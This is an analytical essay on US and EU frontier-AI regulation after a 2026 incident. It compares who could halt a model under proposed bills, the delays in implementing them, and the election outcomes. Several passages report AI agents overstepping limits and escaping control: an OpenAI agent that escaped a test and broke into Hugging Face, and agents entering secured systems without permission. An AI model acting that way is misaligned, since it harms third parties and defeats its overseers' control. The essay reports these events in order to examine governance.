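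*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Clayton's office has legal authority over the intelligence agencies, but that authority does not ordinarily let it order software companies to hire auditors. No AI statute backs the deadline, so it depends on what the companies promised in September and on their wish to stay on good terms with the president.

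Companies may also struggle to meet the deadline with useful audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no independent private market for such audits exists yet, and that the government will have to do them itself at first. A company could hire an inexperienced auditor, have it apply a standard they had agreed on together, and truthfully report that it had complied on time. Still, a deadline creates demand for auditors, which could help a market develop.

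### From one breach to the December drafts

The July breach of Hugging Face is the best case for judging how quickly Washington responds, because it was public, embarrassing and easy to understand. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped from a test and that the company had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards.

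On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner proposed a framework for testing frontier models, along with voluntary incident reporting. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) linked directly to the breach in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day.

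The breach probably improved the reception of these bills more than it shaped their contents. Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page draft containing much of FRONTIER on 4 June, well before the incident was known. Lieu and Moran could hardly have written their bill from scratch in two days, and its terms suggest that they didn't.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured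 testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Politicians offered the bill as the answer to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not apply to that incident, because OpenAI's agent began the break-in during a test, using a model that OpenAI had not released.

Congress then went into recess, with the Senate away until 14 September as more incidents came to light, according to Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). The House had one working week that month before it left to campaign, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said legislation could not be rushed, and Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". A House committee had cleared eleven bills from Obernolte and Trahan's package in July, but none had reached the House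 floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

The September accord, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, was the first national response to take effect and the one that demanded least. Stronger proposals followed the election. On 19 November Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act, and Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In the first week of December the three released a full discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act.

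SAFE gives gradualists some encouragement. It would have officials test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release, which covers the stage at which the July break-in began. It would also make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue. Legislators learned from a failure and corrected a gap in an earlier proposal within twenty weeks. But the correction was only in a draft, so an OpenAI agent that broke into another company in December would have been subject to the same federal law as in July.

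### Who could stop a model

The bills differ most in who would have the power to halt a model, and at what stage. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which shows what a leading company would accept.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | At what point | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | During development, internal use or release, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In the House since July, rewritten since |
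| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, by refusing approval | Just introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | Before release, and in an emergency | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident outside testing | In a House committee since July |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress itself, through the ban, and a new federal department | Before anyone builds it | Sanders plans to revive it in January |
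| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | On evidence of an imminent disaster | Private draft |

Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations for testing. Unlike the earlier bills, it would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. In effect, officials could forbid fully automated research, the one development that Narayanan thinks could invalidate his case for gradual adaptation. A narrower proposal, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides has promoted, would only have CAISI track how much AI contributes to building its successors. That would at least give officials some of the information that METR had to negotiate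 with Anthropic to see.

MONITOR would create a licensing system. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something similar in 2025, which would have had the Energy Department test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A year later, the idea looks much less unusual because the administration has been doing a version of it without a law.

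FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised that threshold for missing capable models. The sponsors partly addressed this by also tying companies' duties to how much they invest in AI research, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte explains.

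An under secretary for AI security would run FRONTIER's system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July text has the commerce secretary appoint this person, although the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. The post attributes this to the hasty renaming of a more junior job in the June draft. Even so, it would leave one of the world's most important regulators with no independent standing if the secretary wanted a dangerous model released.

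Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. It is hard to decide what the ban should cover. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Current models already speed up AI research, if METR is right about Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents got into secured systems without permission in July. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban would apply to products that people use every day. If a model had to meet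 all of them, a company might build a very dangerous one that escaped the ban because it always shut down when told to.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder for the government to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a near-term risk above the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion that Spencer Ackerman attacked. No other agency could suspend a model. The court requirement would probably prevent a repeat of June, when officials acted overnight without going to a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that, but requiring officials to show evidence to someone outside the executive is reasonable whoever proposes it. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER,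 according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The proposal closest to a founding decision comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, who wants every AI company to hold a public charter, as national banks do. It is not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate, and that every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. Parliament controlled the East India Company in much the same way. The plan does not define an AI company, so its reach is unclear, since nearly every large firm now builds or adapts some AI.

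### What an eighteen-month delay would mean

If SAFE became law, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Most of its other measures would start 18 months later, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

One way to judge the delay is to compare it with growth in the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 4.5 times in eighteen months, an increase of about 23-fold. If a model can do two days of somebody's work today, a model eighteen months from now would be able to do about nine weeks of it. If the length doubled every seven months instead, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, the increase would be about sixfold.

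The delay also would not start until the president signed the bill. If Congress took six months to pass it, the rules would take effect two years from now, after six doublings at the faster rate, or a 64-fold increase.

These figures measure how far the technology could move before the rules took effect, not how much stronger AI companies would become relative to the government. A gap in power would mean that a company could safely refuse a government order. A model that can spend nine weeks rewriting an insurance company's software does not help its owner defy a court order, and officials can use better models too. Anthropic obeyed the June order at once, and the doubling trend gives no reason to think it would ignore a similar order in 2028.

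The delay could still weaken the government's power if something irreversible happened in the meantime, such as a company automating its research completely and hiding the result. The secretary's emergency powers are supposed to prevent that. But the evaluators who could alert the secretary to an emergency would probably arrive with the later measures, so for a year and a half the secretary would depend heavily on what the companies chose to report.

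There are good reasons for some delay. An agency has to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and a standard written in a month is likely to be bad. Eighteen months is also much shorter than the decades regulators took over airbags. Legislators could shorten the dangerous part of the delay by starting the simplest duties first. Lieu and Moran would require the rules for their shutdown system within 90 days, and incident reporting takes no longer to prepare.

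### The laws that already exist

US states have gone further than Congress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act as filling a void that Congress had left. According to Tam's *United States*, California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents; New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027; Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028; and Connecticut has concentrated on protecting whistleblowers.

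California can fine an AI developer that fails to publish its safety plan, but it cannot withdraw the developer's model. The law still affects the whole country, because people in every state can read the published plans.

Congress has become friendlier to state AI laws. As introduced, FRONTIER would have barred states from placing several kinds of new obligations on AI developers. Trahan's revised version would override only weaker state laws, and SAFE and MONITOR would also leave stronger ones in place. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her calling SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". A year earlier, the White House was trying to remove the minimum requirements that states had set.

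The European Union has more formal power than any American regulator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model in Europe or withdraw it. But its authority depends on the European market. It is much less clear what the Commission could do about a prototype that a company is still testing in California, the kind of model involved in July.

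Europe also has trouble finding out about AI incidents. The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the uncertain scope of the duty may be partly to blame.

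American reporting rules have a similar weakness. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the federal draft of June. The state laws generally count something as a critical incident only if it has caused harm, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to escape control. The federal draft did not require harm, but it left out this kind of deception. Each set of drafters had a particular kind of accident in mind, so an agent that quietly enters another company's network during a test and injures nobody could fall outside several definitions at once. If nobody has to report such incidents, governments can't correct the problem by gradually adapting their rules.

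### What voters decided in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party also gained six governorships and full control of six more states. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

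Voters certainly gave politicians a reason to pay attention to AI. Lau and colleagues go further and think voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on it. But the poll combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. If half of the 56 per cent who called the issue a major factor were thinking mainly of data centres, AI itself mattered greatly to only 28 per cent. The answer also doesn't show whether they favoured or opposed AI and data centres. A construction worker who hoped for a job building a data centre could truthfully have called the issue a major factor.

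The ballot measures are clearer evidence, but of something narrower. A county that refuses a data centre makes a decision about land, water and power lines. The company can build in another county, and the vote does not affect who may stop its models. If enough places held such votes, they could slow the whole industry, which would suit people who want a pause, but they would still not settle who has final authority.

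The poll that Austin cited has the same flaw, because it combined a pause in AI development with a pause in data-centre building. A survey would give much better evidence of a mandate if it separated these subjects and asked people whether they would rather give the final say to the president, an independent agency, the courts or the companies. *Transformer*'s own poll, which Hashim and colleagues mention, comes a little closer, finding that voters want the next president to support a slowdown. But a voter could want a slowdown and still distrust every institution that might enforce it.

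The AI industry funded both sides of the campaign. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which favours more regulation. These figures cover only early contributions, so they can't show which side's money worked better. An article in *Transformer* predicts that spending on AI in the 2028 elections will far exceed spending in the midterms.

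The new Democratic majorities may find it hard to pass bills. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. SAFE had one Republican sponsor in early December. The kill switch has somewhat better prospects, since Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports one for models that "go rogue".

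Democrats are also competing with one another. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee of both houses, lost his challenge for the party's Senate leadership on 1 December. He has compared the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*.

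Congress seemed most likely to act soon on chips. After a scandal over sales to China, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposed text would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China. Such a ban would strengthen the US government's position against China, but it would not address who controls the models that American companies build with those chips.

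### Layers without a final authority

The tests for a decisive settlement give a fairly consistent picture of all this activity.

| Measure | Assigns final authority? | Binds the losers? | Within a few years? | Hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Only over foreigners' access | Yes | Yes, overnight | No, officials lifted it in 18 days |
| September accord and auditor deadline | No | Only while they consent | Yes | No |
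| State laws | No | Yes, on disclosure and audits | Yes | No, Congress could override them |
| EU powers | Yes, over the European market | Probably, though the largest powers are new | Roughly, five years from proposal to full powers | Fairly |
| SAFE AI Act, if it passed | Yes, over release | Yes | Yes | Fairly |

Governments have responded almost entirely by layering, which means adding new rules without replacing old ones. Officials stretched export law to cover a chatbot, then added voluntary reviews, a voluntary accord, and a deadline for the accord. The states added their own rules, and the December bills would build on those without removing them. None of these steps required anyone to decide who has final authority over frontier AI.

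SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER would come closer to a decisive settlement, because each would give a public official legal power to keep a model off the market. Any of them might also last, since the vetoes and Senate rules that make such a law hard to pass would make it just as hard to repeal. But Congress could still change it, as it changed the rules for bomb fuel and railways, so even SAFE would only begin such a settlement.

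Layered laws could produce conflicting decisions in an emergency. If Congress passed both SAFE and the AI Kill Switch Act, the Commerce Department could clear a model that Homeland Security then ordered its owner to shut down. Both departments answer to the president, who could quickly settle the disagreement by dismissing either secretary. In practice, the president would have the last word without Congress having debated whether the president should have it.

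That would satisfy Luckey, who wants such decisions made by someone voters can remove. It should worry anyone who agrees with Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar about coups, since the same president might control the government's own access to the best models. Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic proposes, would make it harder for a president to halt a critic's model out of spite, but it would not help if the secretary let a friendly company release a dangerous model.
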